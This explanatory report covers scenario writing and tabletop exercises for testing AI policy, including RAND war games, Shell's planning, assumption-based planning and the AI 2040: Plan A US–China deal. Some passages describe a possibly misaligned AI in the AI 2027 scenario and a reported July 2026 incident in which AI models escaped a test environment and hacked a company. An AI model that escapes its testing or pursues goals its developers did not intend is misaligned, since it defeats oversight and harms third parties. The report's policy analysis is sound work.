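# Testing AI policy with scenarios and tabletop exercises: how it is done and what it can prove

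## What it means to test a policy with a scenario

Scenario testing examines a policy before it takes effect. Researchers either write a dated, step-by-step account of a future in which governments adopt the policy, or have people play the governments and companies that would carry it out. In both cases, they look for places where the policy fails. Analysts in the United States developed both techniques in the 1950s to think about nuclear war. Oil company planners took up the written form around 1970, and since about 2021 a small number of researchers have applied it to advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

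One proposal for governing AI is that the United States and China agree to pause development of the most capable systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers the full text of a treaty close to this and acknowledges its drawbacks. The US would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. People can weigh these drawbacks against the dangers of unchecked AI without asking what would have to happen, and in what year, for the pause to hold.

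*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a post from the AI Futures Project, the research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how its writers put such a pause into a story. They wanted the two countries to sign an agreement before either had a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that outdoes the best human programmers. They then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying what the other side was doing, and that much of this technology did not exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American crash programme for Covid vaccines, earlier in the story. They also changed their own current policy priorities.

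This is a modest example, and it comes from the group's account of its own work. Arms control was already known to depend on verification, and the 2025 treaty proposal also centres on it because the parties do not trust each other. The story added a point about timing. If the two presidents sign in a given year, someone must have started building the verification instruments well before then, with public money, under governments that had not yet agreed to anything. A policy dependency is a condition like this one, which must hold for the policy to work and often must hold before the policy starts.

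The writer also has to decide who acts next and what each government does when it sees a way out of the agreement, since both still have the reasons to race that they had before signing. Something will also go wrong. *A short summary of AI 2040*, an outside reader's digest of the group's 2026 scenario, gives two ways even a complete and permanent pause could fail. The agreement could collapse after some years or decades and the race could resume, perhaps in a worse political climate, or somebody could build the forbidden system in secret, a risk that grows the longer the pause lasts.

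### Coherent, plausible, probable

In this report, a scenario is a concrete, dated account of one way the future could go, written without a claim that it is the likely one. A forecast is a claim about the future with a stated probability that can later be scored. For example, "The US and China will sign a pause by the end of 2029, 5 percent" (an invented number) is a forecast, while a story of how they come to sign is a scenario. People in the field use the terms more loosely. The AI Futures Project calls its 2025 scenario, AI 2027, "a descriptive forecast", and some planners use "scenario" for a combination of assumptions with no story. A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based game in which people play the actors in a scenario and decide, turn by turn, what to do.

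Someone who defends a scenario may be claiming that it is coherent, plausible or probable, and can easily switch between these claims without noticing.

Coherence means that the parts of the story do not contradict each other or the actors' known incentives. The first draft of the pause story had a coherence problem because two rivals relied on promises that neither could check. A careful reader can find such a fault from the text and some knowledge of the actors, and the writer can fix it by rewriting.

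Plausibility depends partly on who is reading. The Hudson Institute, founded by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, says in *The Use of Scenarios* that a plausible scenario must start from a reasonable version of the present and show decision-makers behaving as analysts and policymakers are likely to expect. But one commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that reasoning from incentives fails for leaders who act on ego or whim, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. That reader would find a story implausible if every state in it sensibly pursued its interests, even though this makes the story coherent. *The Use of Scenarios* also warns against relying too heavily on plausibility, because many past events seem plausible "only because they have actually occurred".

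Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps, each 90 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 35 percent chance of coming true, however well it reads. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls the group's scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", though "plausible enough to aim for". These phrases describe the scenario as plausible without giving its probability. When Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, interviewed Kokotajlo about the plan, one topic was why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. Such an estimate can change without any change to the scenario itself.

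A coherent and plausible scenario is enough to show that a plan has a gap. Estimating how often the gap would matter requires a probability, which has to come from somewhere other than the scenario.

### Crisis games, oil prices and AI

The word "scenario" came to strategy from Hollywood, where it was a slightly dated term for the outline of a proposed film. According to *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024), the screenwriter Leo Rosten introduced it to his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with US Air Force funding. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) recounts how Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and so convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. Kahn insisted that these paths were hypothetical and saw no use in assigning them probabilities.

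Other people at RAND played the crises out as games. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of these games, describes two rival versions from the mid-1950s, both called "Cold War Game". In the mathematicians' version, players jointly managed nineteen countries with simple five-commodity economies and could see one another's boards. A table set the damage from a hydrogen bomb in advance, such as the loss of between 30 and 60 percent of a country's capital. Players used the bombs repeatedly. In one game the US and the Soviet Union opened with them, and a third player, who ran a synthetic Middle East, then occupied both countries.

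RAND's social scientists found this design ridiculous and built their own game. They played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956, and nobody launched a nuclear weapon in any round. Area specialists played the American, Soviet and West European governments and made their moves secretly through referees, who could rule out any move as unreasonable for that country. A committee called "Nature" added events that no government controls, such as famines, new technologies and the deaths of important people. Three senior American diplomats joined for the last round, and thirteen people spent nearly all their time on it for a month.

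*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to the realism of the second game, which made players feel the weight of their decisions. Realism may explain it, but the two games also differed in who played, what the players could see and whether the rules put a fixed price on a bomb. The mathematicians' readiness to use the bombs has no certain explanation, as the article acknowledges. It is safer to conclude that one institution gamed the same conflict with two designs within a few years and got opposite results. Neither result could show how likely nuclear war was.

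The social scientists claimed less than that for their game. Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, listed its uses as education, finding research problems, and testing a strategy "prior to the test made by history itself". Averch and Lavin (1964) reported on three later RAND games about crises in Europe in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, and wrote that such games "do not serve predictive purposes". They also gave the best reason for playing a scenario out, which is that a writer who makes up the adversary's behaviour cannot be surprised by it. A game required three or four people for two to four weeks of preparation and control, plus five to a dozen players for a few part-days.

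Averch and Lavin acknowledged that their players lacked the background of real officials, and that nobody in their games undercut or diverted a decision once a team had made it. The second omission is serious in a test of policy, because the agencies and companies that would carry out a pause could still undercut or divert it after two presidents had signed it.

Games did sometimes reveal a missing prerequisite. RAND's *A focus on gaming for research*, which is a brochure and so not a neutral source, traces the idea of the US–Soviet hotline to a 1961 RAND game. If that is right, the game identified something both sides would need in a crisis and did not have, which is the same kind of finding as the missing verification technology.

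Planners at the oil company Shell had a different problem, which was that managers couldn't use their first scenarios. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes the four his team wrote in the early 1970s. One continued existing trends, one tripled the tax that oil-producing governments took, one assumed low economic growth, and one moved demand towards coal and nuclear power. Each was internally consistent and the set covered a wide range, but Shell's top managers could do nothing with it. For the next set, the planners started from the actors. They found that Iran's reserves would shrink relative to its production under every scenario, and concluded that Iran would stop trying to expand output and try to raise prices instead. The introduction to Wack's article says the method prepared Shell's management for the oil crisis of 1973, though not for its timing. That judgement was made in hindsight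 by a friendly source, but the two sets still show that consistent scenarios were easy to write and that the useful conclusions came from asking what each actor would want to do next.

The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning* describes a 1985 session in which Shell's planners told managers that it was now April 1986 and oil had fallen from $30 a barrel to $16, then asked what their governments and competitors would do. Answering those questions was close to playing the scenario rather than just reading it.

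RAND's "Day After" exercises of the 1990s, which covered nuclear proliferation and, later, attacks on computer networks, combined the two more formally. Participants worked through a future crisis and its aftermath, then returned to the present and discussed what the government should do now to prepare. This last step is the valuable part for testing a policy, because it turns a failure in the scenario into a list of things to start early.

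In AI, this work began in 2021, when AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, organised a workshop on "vignettes", short histories of how the technology might develop. Kokotajlo wrote one that ran to 2026. In 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published AI 2027, a much longer story of rapid progress and its dangers. The AI Futures Project followed it in 2026 with AI 2040: Plan A, which describes how the US and China might delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The group also runs a tabletop exercise, which it values because each participant follows the incentives of a role, so the writer doesn't have to imagine everyone's moves alone.

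### Several futures or one plan

Shell's method of writing several futures and preparing for each is now the classic form of scenario planning. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) calls scenarios coherent and credible stories and says that they "are not projections, predictions, or preferences". Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends the approach for AI, starts from a few uncertain features of the world. If a planner picks two, such as the time until AI matches people at most mental work and the difficulty of making such AI safe, and gives each three possible values, there are nine scenarios, and the planner can test a strategy against all of them by hand. With more features, this soon becomes impossible. One study in the group's review has fourteen features, which combine into more than 15 million scenarios, and its researchers needed expert surveys and a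 computational method to reduce these to four.

Testing one plan does the opposite. The writer holds the policy fixed and tells a single story in enough detail for the policy to fail in it. The AI Futures Project calls its version scenario scrutiny, and considers it closely related to scenario planning but meant to check and strengthen an individual proposal. *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, from Kahn's Hudson Institute, describes an earlier form of the idea, a "normative" approach in which the analyst first sets a goal, even a rather implausible one such as total arms control, and then asks what sequence of events might lead there. A scenario of this kind expresses a preference, and AI 2040 deliberately breaks the Shell rule by doing so.

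A plan may succeed in its scenario because the writer chose favorable conditions for it. The AI Futures Project grants that a plausible success story does not make a policy good overall, and it names anchoring on one scenario as perhaps the biggest risk of writing one. A serious test of a single plan therefore borrows from classic scenario planning and tries the same policy in futures that the writer did not choose for it.

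### Why people use the method for AI

Forecasters normally start with how often something has happened in similar cases. The largest questions about AI have few similar cases. As Convergence Analysis points out, nobody can count how many times humanity has survived the arrival of transformative AI. Debate has not settled these questions either. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks for subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Participants argued for months and had incentives to persuade each other, but the two groups still ended far apart on the risk of human extinction from AI.

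The Hudson text offered scenarios as a partial remedy for this sort of shortage, as artificial "case histories" where real ones are few. But an invented case contains only what its writer put there. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) used three plausible AI emergencies to look for gaps in the US government's ability to detect and respond to them. In one, employees at an AI company are alarmed by a new system and do not know whom in government to contact. The paper recommends a hotline with specialist staff and regular government interviews with employees. The scenario illustrates why a missing contact would matter, but it is not evidence that the contact is missing. Somebody has to establish that by examining the government as it is.

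Testing a policy with scenarios also doesn't remove the need to forecast. Convergence Analysis notes that a given strategy is more likely to work in some scenarios and fail in others, so someone has to judge which scenarios are likelier. Wack thought that looking for better forecasts was the wrong response to uncertainty, and Kahn worked without probabilities. For AI policy, Convergence Analysis's position seems stronger, because a government that can fund only one crash programme cannot prepare equally for every coherent scenario.

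The researcher roughly begins by listing what the policy depends on, then writes a history in which governments adopt it, and checks that history for contradictions and against other futures. It is worth deciding what the results show only after other people have played through the scenario. The list comes first because writers who start with the plot tend to assume whatever it needs without noticing. The list will still be incomplete. The AI Futures Project did not notice that it was missing verification technology until it had written a signing date into its scenario.

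## Listing what a policy depends on and writing the scenario

Around 1990, while helping the US Army plan how it would fight up to thirty years ahead, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed a procedure for listing what a plan depends on. The Army's planners had been extrapolating trends, which works badly when the future is very uncertain. The procedure, described in *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), instead starts from an existing plan and identifies the assumptions behind it. It improves a plan but does not produce one, so a policy researcher needs at least a draft proposal before using it.

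### Finding the assumptions that carry a plan

Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's operations or plans. Planners list even the assumptions they are sure of, because the most disruptive surprises tend to come from judgements that everyone has started treating as facts.

In assumption-based planning, an assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it. The Army's draft doctrine assumed that the Army would fight alongside allies. The Army had spent heavily on preparing for this, but it would have operated in much the same way alone, so the assumption was not important. The doctrine also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, and it made little sense if they were not. Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* calls assumptions like the one about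 the weapons "load-bearing". A policy's load-bearing assumptions are the dependencies that the planner expects to hold.

The best places to look for a plan's assumptions are statements that reflect a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" rules something out, so one can ask what the world must be like for that to be the right choice, whereas "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" rules out almost nothing. The RAND team also interviewed the people who had drafted the doctrine, and identified 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight unstated. Of the nine examples they published, they considered only the unstated ones even arguably important. This is one small case, but it makes sense, since people write down the assumptions they have already thought about.

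The next step is to mark the assumptions that a plausible event could make false within the plan's lifetime. The planner has to consider what could happen, but most people drift into predicting what will. To prevent this, the RAND team told 16 experts to imagine that they had been asleep for thirty years and had to work out the Army's new role by asking ten yes-or-no questions about the world. The experts asked, for instance, whether the United Nations now had a serious military force and whether there was another superpower. The team used these questions as a list of possible changes and matched them with the assumptions through discussion, but admits it had no systematic method for doing so. Outsiders are often better at this step than people within the organisation.

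Dewar and colleagues advise against striking out unlikely failures this early. They point out that the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe once seemed unlikely enough to strike out.

For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, the planner then prepares three things:

- **Signposts** are observable events which show that the assumption is failing. They should be unambiguous and hard to fake. Technology supplies fairly good ones, because a demonstration usually precedes a working weapon by a known interval. Politics supplies worse ones. The RAND team wanted to know when the United Nations was replacing the US as the world's policeman, and no single UN mission would have settled it. The planner should also name who will watch for each signpost, often another organisation.
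- **Shaping actions** protect the assumption. Dewar's example is a person with an unreliable car who has planned a dinner at a restaurant and takes the car to a garage beforehand.
- **Hedging actions** prepare for the assumption to fail anyway. The same person asks a neighbour today whether the neighbour's car will be free on Friday.

Hedges are harder to think of, so Dewar and colleagues recommend writing a short scenario in which the assumption has already failed. In a case they retell, Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for a North Atlantic gas field and assumed that gas prices would stay high. Its planners imagined a reforming Soviet Union that sold cheap gas to Western Europe. They watched for the politicians and economists who might lead such a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and the company hedged by working harder to cut the platform's cost.

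Because planners cannot take every protective action at once, Dewar and colleagues decide which are urgent by comparing the time each action needs with the warning that the signposts will give. An action can wait if the warning will come early enough, or if no warning is likely but the action would still work quickly after the assumption has failed. Otherwise, work on it should start now.

There is little evidence that this process prevents surprises. Dewar writes that prevented surprises are difficult to measure directly, and offers anecdotes instead. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume an endless boom, and the market turned before the company had fully considered the alternative. He also reports that a typical application turns up one or two hidden assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable. That is reason enough to make the list, though it doesn't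 show that the list is complete.

Planners can also find the right assumption and then ignore it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare about the war games that Japanese commanders held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one game, the officer playing the Americans waited to the north with his fleet and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The commanders dismissed the result because they believed the Americans did not know they were coming, but the Americans did know and did much the same thing in the real battle.

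### Writing what happens next

The researcher then uses the list to write a scenario that starts in the present. In its October 2025 post on scenario scrutiny, the AI Futures Project recommends asking "what happens next?" and "is the world in equilibrium?" throughout. The world is in equilibrium if every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the constraints it faces. If a government or company in the scenario could serve its interests better by acting differently, the writer has to have it do so or explain why it doesn't. Ignorance and failure to coordinate are acceptable explanations.

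The scenario should go into more detail when it reaches something the policy depends on. Each of these dependencies needs a date and somebody who brings it about. The scenario doesn't have to be long, and the group says that even one page is better than nothing.

The post describes six faults that this kind of writing can expose. One is that a proposal is an "applause light", an appeal to values that nobody opposes. The group's example is a call for the democratic, multinational development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks, as a person can. Someone who tries to write about its first year will have to decide which countries join, who votes and where the computers are, and may find that they have no view on any of it.

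Following a policy forward in time can show where the analogy behind it fails. For example, the case for answering AGI with retraining programmes draws on past automation, when displaced workers moved into new jobs. If AI automates all office work and the workers retrain for manual jobs, the writer has to say how long the automated researchers would take to solve robotics, which would let AI do those jobs too. This objection assumes that AI can do nearly everything, which a defender of retraining would dispute, but writing the scenario at least lets both sides see where they disagree.

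Other proposals leave out what happens after they succeed. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the post quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern asking what the winner would do next. Suppose the US has AGI a year before China. It could use the year to sabotage Chinese projects by hacking, threaten air strikes, license the technology to Beijing, or enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. These choices lead to very different worlds, and the goal of winning the race doesn't determine which one the US would make.

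Optimistic assumptions often involve an actor failing to pursue its own interests for no apparent reason. The post gives the example of a writer who describes an international safety agreement but forgets that the signatories would otherwise be racing and are probably looking for ways out. Readers can find other optimistic assumptions by asking, for example, what would happen if the head of the leading company secretly wanted to be a dictator, or if AI developed slowly enough for China to build its own chip industry.

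The other two faults are inconsistency, as in the pause without verification technology, and missing the main problem. To illustrate missing the main problem, the group takes a law that makes AI developers liable for harm and adds it to the AI 2027 scenario. In that story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that makes its research fifty times faster but may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain can continue and risk losing control, or shut the system down and lose the race. The liability law may have prevented some risky products earlier, but it does not help with this choice.

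The group calls its examples oversimplified and invented most of them to make a point. A sharp reader could have found several of these faults without any story. The verification case is better evidence because it records a change the writers made to a real plan.

### The missing verification technology

When the AI Futures Project noticed that the pause in its scenario needed verification devices that nobody had built, it moved the work on those devices earlier. Delaying the signing might have let one country build a superhuman coder first.

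How much earlier depends on how long the devices take to develop. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the scenario that came out of this work, AI 2040: Plan A, estimates one to two years. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a digest of an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions, with perhaps another 0.1 to 1 percent added to the price of each new data centre. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a designated verification team inside a single national AI project. That would make one team clearly responsible for the work, but only if the US had such a project.

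The table presents the example in a form a planner could use. The development time and hardware cost come from these sources, and the other entries are illustrative.

| Dependency | Lead time | Owner | Signpost of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices that show whether a data centre is keeping to the pause | One to two years to develop, then time to install | A government verification programme | No working prototype a year before the planned signing |
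| Money for the first devices (single-digit billions of dollars) | At least one budget cycle before development starts | Congress | The budget passes without it |
| Chinese confidence in the devices | Long enough for Chinese engineers to examine the design | Both governments | China declines to test a shared prototype |
| A record of where the large stocks of AI chips are | Complete before signing | Trade agencies and chip makers | Large shipments that nobody can trace |
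| Neither side has a superhuman coder yet | None; AI progress sets the deadline | AI companies and government testers | An AI matches the best programmers on long projects |

Suppose the two governments sign at the start of 2029. If development takes two years, it has to begin by the start of 2027. If installing the devices takes another year (an invented figure), development should have begun at the start of 2026. Dewar's rule about warning also implies that the programme should start now. A frightening accident might suddenly make the governments willing to sign, and nobody would get two years' notice of that. If work began only after the accident, the devices would come too late.

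The crash programme is a shaping action. Hedging would also be sensible, for example by drafting a weaker agreement that the two countries could check with inspectors and existing records if the devices are late.

Some of the rows list assumptions that the fix itself introduced. Dewar warns that planning adds its own assumptions, and gives the example of a company that responds to a competitor by building a novel factory, which makes it dependent on equipment deliveries and steady interest rates. Similarly, moving the verification programme earlier makes the plan depend on money from Congress and on China's trust in devices that Americans may have designed.

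The owner column also deserves more attention than writers usually give it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post observed that every concrete scenario contains unstated assumptions about who may decide, who can override whom, and who complies without enforcement. The commenter argued that a story in which nobody has the authority to pause or verify anything is not a stress test. By this standard, an entry such as "both governments" is weak, and a serious planner would replace it with an office and a legal power.

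Writing the story out in full did not reveal every dependency. After publication, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario perhaps should have had more serious American regulation before the deal, because he thinks China is more likely to agree once the US has begun to regulate its own companies.

### Trying out a draft law

A bill is easier to test in this way than a broad plan, because it already has definitions, deadlines and named officials. *The Frontier Scenario*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, follows a fictional company, Unicorn AI, through a year under an invented "Responsible Frontier AI Act" modelled on the group's own proposals.

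Unicorn plans a training run at about four times the law's computing threshold, so its lawyers can tell that the law applies. Within 60 days the company files a safety framework, which states the capability levels at which it must add safeguards. A team of 10 to 12 federal examiners starts work at the company. When Unicorn wants to use a new model internally, it gives 45 days' notice, and a separate federal team gets 30 days to test the model. The testers get stronger offensive hacking out of the model than Unicorn's own staff did, enough to cross a threshold in the company's framework. Unicorn has seven days to respond to a findings letter, and it halts internal use of the model while it improves its tests and safeguards. The dispute ends in a few weeks without becoming public.

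The narrative makes the proposal much easier to understand, and the group describes it as illustrative rather than predictive. But it doesn't test the proposal very hard, because Unicorn never tries moves such as going to court over the findings letter or hiring the examiner-in-charge away from the government, which a real company would at least consider. Unicorn also has a reason to set its thresholds as high as the regulator will accept, since the government holds it to rules it wrote itself.

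The story leaves some of the things it depends on unexplored. Unicorn is the twelfth company under the law, so if all twelve had examiner teams of the same size, the government would need 120 to 144 people with security clearances and enough expertise to judge the work of frontier laboratories. It would also need the specialist testers, at a national laboratory with special powers over hiring and pay. Recruiting all these people would take time, but the story begins with everyone already in place.

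The group also introduces the narrative with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. The fictional law requires a federal check before a finished model goes into internal use, but no check on training. A model could therefore escape during its developer's own tests, before the federal testers arrived. The resident examiners might notice in time, but the story doesn't include such an escape.

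Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a lawyer who once held a senior post at the US Federal Trade Commission, took the reverse approach and considered how people could deliberately misuse a law. In *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, he tested SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, shortly before the legislature's final votes. He applied a version of the equilibrium question to officials, and reasoned that prosecutors gain from winning cases against big targets and that settlements count as wins even though no court has examined the law.

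In his first story, set in 2030, a security company sends out a faulty update that stops millions of Californian computers from starting. A small subcontractor had checked the code with a tool built partly on a large developer's AI model. The damage is $400 million, below the bill's $500 million threshold for this kind of harm. But the bill also covers other grave harms "of comparable severity", and an ambitious prosecutor uses this phrase to pursue the AI developer, the richest of the three companies. The prosecutor then treats the accident itself as the best evidence that the developer did not take reasonable care.

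In Chilson's other story, officials want to stop AI development altogether. An earlier draft required developers to certify that a model was safe before training it, and the officials could have read this as giving them the power to withhold approval. The later draft only required developers to "transmit" a safety protocol, which was harder to read that way. But officials could still open an investigation and ask a court to halt development until the investigation ended.

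These stories lead to specific words that a legislator could change, so they are more useful as tests than the account of Unicorn's year. They don't show how often prosecutors would behave like this. Chilson had opposed the bill from the start, and he deliberately made his prosecutor as aggressive as possible. He concludes that developers should expect prosecutors to treat them as liable after any serious incident, whatever the facts, but a single worst-case story can't support that. How prosecutors would have used the bill is unknown because it never became law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in a message dated 29 September 2024, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work.

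The two approaches work better together. Somebody drafting a frontier AI law could first write a scenario of a year in which everyone cooperates, to find out what staff and deadlines the law needs. They could then rewrite that year twice, once with a hostile official and once with an evasive company.

### Costs and objections

The AI Futures Project acknowledges several drawbacks of scenarios besides the risk of anchoring on a single one. A story does not show which parts its writers are confident about, and it would be awkward to write that the US nationalises AGI "with 38% probability". Readers also can't tell which details matter to the argument, so debates may get stuck on trivial ones. The group suggests footnotes and supplements. A dependency list would also help, because it separates the details the argument relies on from the rest.

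Scenarios also take longer to read than a list of principles, so a busy official will still need a short list. Being concrete can also make writers more confident while they are still confused about something they glossed over. The group recommends outside reviewers for this problem. It also warns that vivid stories feel more probable than they are, an effect psychologists have studied in some detail.

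Some readers reject the equilibrium question. The commenter who brought up Donald Trump's tariffs also argued that if Xi Jinping insulted Trump on television, American policy would shift massively even though the two countries' interests had stayed the same. Someone replying on the group's behalf called equilibrium a sanity check. It counts against a plan if it works only when a major actor behaves against its incentives, but the writer may still argue that this particular president probably will do so.

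This deals with plans that need a leader to be irrational in a helpful direction, but not with plans that are sound while leaders pursue their interests and collapse when one loses his temper. A US–China pause could easily be the second kind. The remedy is to treat "both leaders will act on their countries' interests" as another load-bearing assumption and to write at least one version of the scenario in which it fails. The hedge might be to leave routine inspections to technical staff, so that inspections continue even if the leaders quarrel.

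Defenders of liability can raise the other objection, that it fails in AI 2027 only because the scenario is about a race and a misaligned AI. If the main danger is criminals misusing AI products, the courts still work after the harm is done, and the prospect of paying damages gives the developer a reason to be careful. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and also that liability may be worth having as part of a larger package. It criticizes people who expect the race and the misaligned AI but propose liability anyway.

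For modest policies like this, the group suggests that the writer instead add the policy to the future they consider most likely and see what changes. If the outcome stays the same, the writer looks for a scenario in which the policy does matter, then asks how likely that scenario is and how much they had to change the original story to reach it.

This is fairer than the OpenBrain example, which tests liability at the moment of crisis, when it can help least. A law passed in 2026 might have changed what insurers demanded or which products OpenBrain released, and a fair test has to follow those changes from then on. They may well make no difference, but that would show only that liability does little in a future like the one in AI 2027. How much this counts against the law depends on how likely such a future is. The writer also has to judge how far the story was bent, and somebody who already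 favours liability will probably think it needed very little bending.

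## A full example: AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project spent about a year applying its method to one large proposal, a deal between the United States and China to slow down AI. The result, AI 2040: Plan A, is a year-by-year history that runs to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on how the deal would work. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026 and said it had six authors, including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who had both worked on AI 2027. The details below are from the July version, and Kokotajlo has since named parts he would change.

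In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and the new government makes the deal with China in 2029. The two countries forbid intelligence explosions, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and progress keeps speeding up. Companies have to publish how they train their models, which helps firms elsewhere catch up. If the deal collapses, both sides destroy the computing power they have added since signing it. Each government regulates its own companies, and the others can see how. AI still improves quickly and matches the best human experts by the mid-2030s. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks it would have come ten years earlier without the deal.

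Many readers have argued about whether they want this future. The scenario has a narrower use as a policy test. It shows what such a deal would depend on and how well its writers can defend each part.

### Who has to behave realistically

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text without taking an author's credit, explains the scenario's main rule in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America "makes only good choices", while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when they have a reason to.

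"AI 2040: Plan A" applies the equilibrium question from the group's own guidance to Beijing but not to Washington. The scenario can therefore show, at most, what would happen if the US adopted the policy, and it provides no evidence that the US would.

The writers spent more time on why China would agree than on most other points. They argue that Chinese leaders would share American worries about the speed of change, social disruption and a possible catastrophe. They also think that China, which is behind in AI, would gain from an enforced agreement that kept the two countries level.

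In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July 2026, Kokotajlo describes the rule differently. He says that readers should take the main recommendations as recommendations and, by default, everything else as a prediction of what would happen if governments followed them. For example, the US government in the story pays its citizens a dividend from AI-driven growth, then extends it to foreigners at a lower rate. The writers would prefer a higher rate, but they predicted that a real government would pay less.

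The two rules conflict slightly. An America that made only good choices, by the writers' own standards, would have paid the higher rate. "AI 2040: Plan A" seems to have America choose wisely about the deal but fairly ordinarily about some of what follows, and readers have to work out which kind of choice each one is.

### From chips to a deal that lasts

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to be safe for each even if the other tries to cheat. Plan A bases the deal on specialised AI chips, which are easier to count than ideas or researchers.

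New chips are the easier part. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the US and Huawei in China, design them, and only a few factories make them. The US and Chinese governments allow sales only to licensed customers and send inspectors to the factories. Alexander thinks this is easy because all of these companies are in the US, China or places that depend on one of the two. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and leverage, and would bargain over access and security guarantees.

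The governments must also find the chips that companies have already bought. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and sales records help investigators trace the rest. AI 2040: Plan A estimates that these methods would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Owners then move the chips to licensed data centres, where the other country's inspectors can check that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody is training a forbidden system.

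That equipment is the missing verification technology, which would take one to two years to build. Kokotajlo now says that the plan doesn't strictly require it, because inspectors could visit every data centre tomorrow and check by touch that the chips are cold and switched off. The chips would earn nothing until a monitored system was running, which he thinks would take six to 18 months with a crash programme. In the story, governments reduce the lost income by fitting existing data centres with kits that let them serve customers but not carry out large training runs.

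So if the devices are late, the deal is still possible but more expensive. The expense could still prevent it, since a president would have to shut down a very large industry for months on the basis of an agreement with a rival.

Friedman doubts that even the writers' schedule is realistic. He reports that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. In the story, it takes about three years to get from there to accounting for nearly all of the world's AI chips.

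### Why the plan ends in 2040

The deal must then last long enough to be worth making, but two weaknesses limit how long the writers can make it last.

Alexander asks readers to assume that China has hidden the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors don't find and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The writers calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to reach its own intelligence explosion, so the open projects must get what they want from the deal before then.

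The other weakness is that the deal may collapse. Alexander compares it with arms control agreements. The START and New START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, but Russia's war in Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023, and New START expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that the two countries in the deal should finish what they want to do within a decade or two. Improving technology sets another, looser time limit, because inspectors can't watch every university computer once machines of that size can train a dangerous system.

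Because of these limits, "AI 2040: Plan A" recommends letting AI keep advancing under the deal instead of stopping it for good. It rejects a full shutdown, which it calls Plan S, mainly on the grounds that a shutdown would probably be unstable and hard to get governments to accept.

The table gives the probabilities that team members have assigned to the plan. Some come from *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a post by one of the scenario's authors that also draws on colleagues' supplements.

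| Event | Estimate | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Governments adopt Plan A | 3–15 percent, depending on the author | Friedman |
| Governments adopt Plan A or something like it | 5–20 percent | *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* |
| The deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years | About 48 percent | Friedman; *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* rounds it to 50 |
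| A secret project overtakes the deal, or is on course to, within ten years | About 20 percent | *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* |
| Total catastrophe, if governments adopt Plan A | Roughly 15 percent | *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* |

The first two rows differ partly because the second covers more outcomes. Taken at face value, the lower range and the 48 percent together imply a chance of about 1.5 to 8 percent that governments adopt the plan and it is still in good order ten years later. In the story, it has to last eleven years, from 2029 to 2040. If we assume for simplicity that the risk of collapse is the same every year, it is about 6 percent a year, and the deal has a 27 percent chance of surviving for twenty years. This supports the writers' decision to hurry, if their estimate is roughly right.

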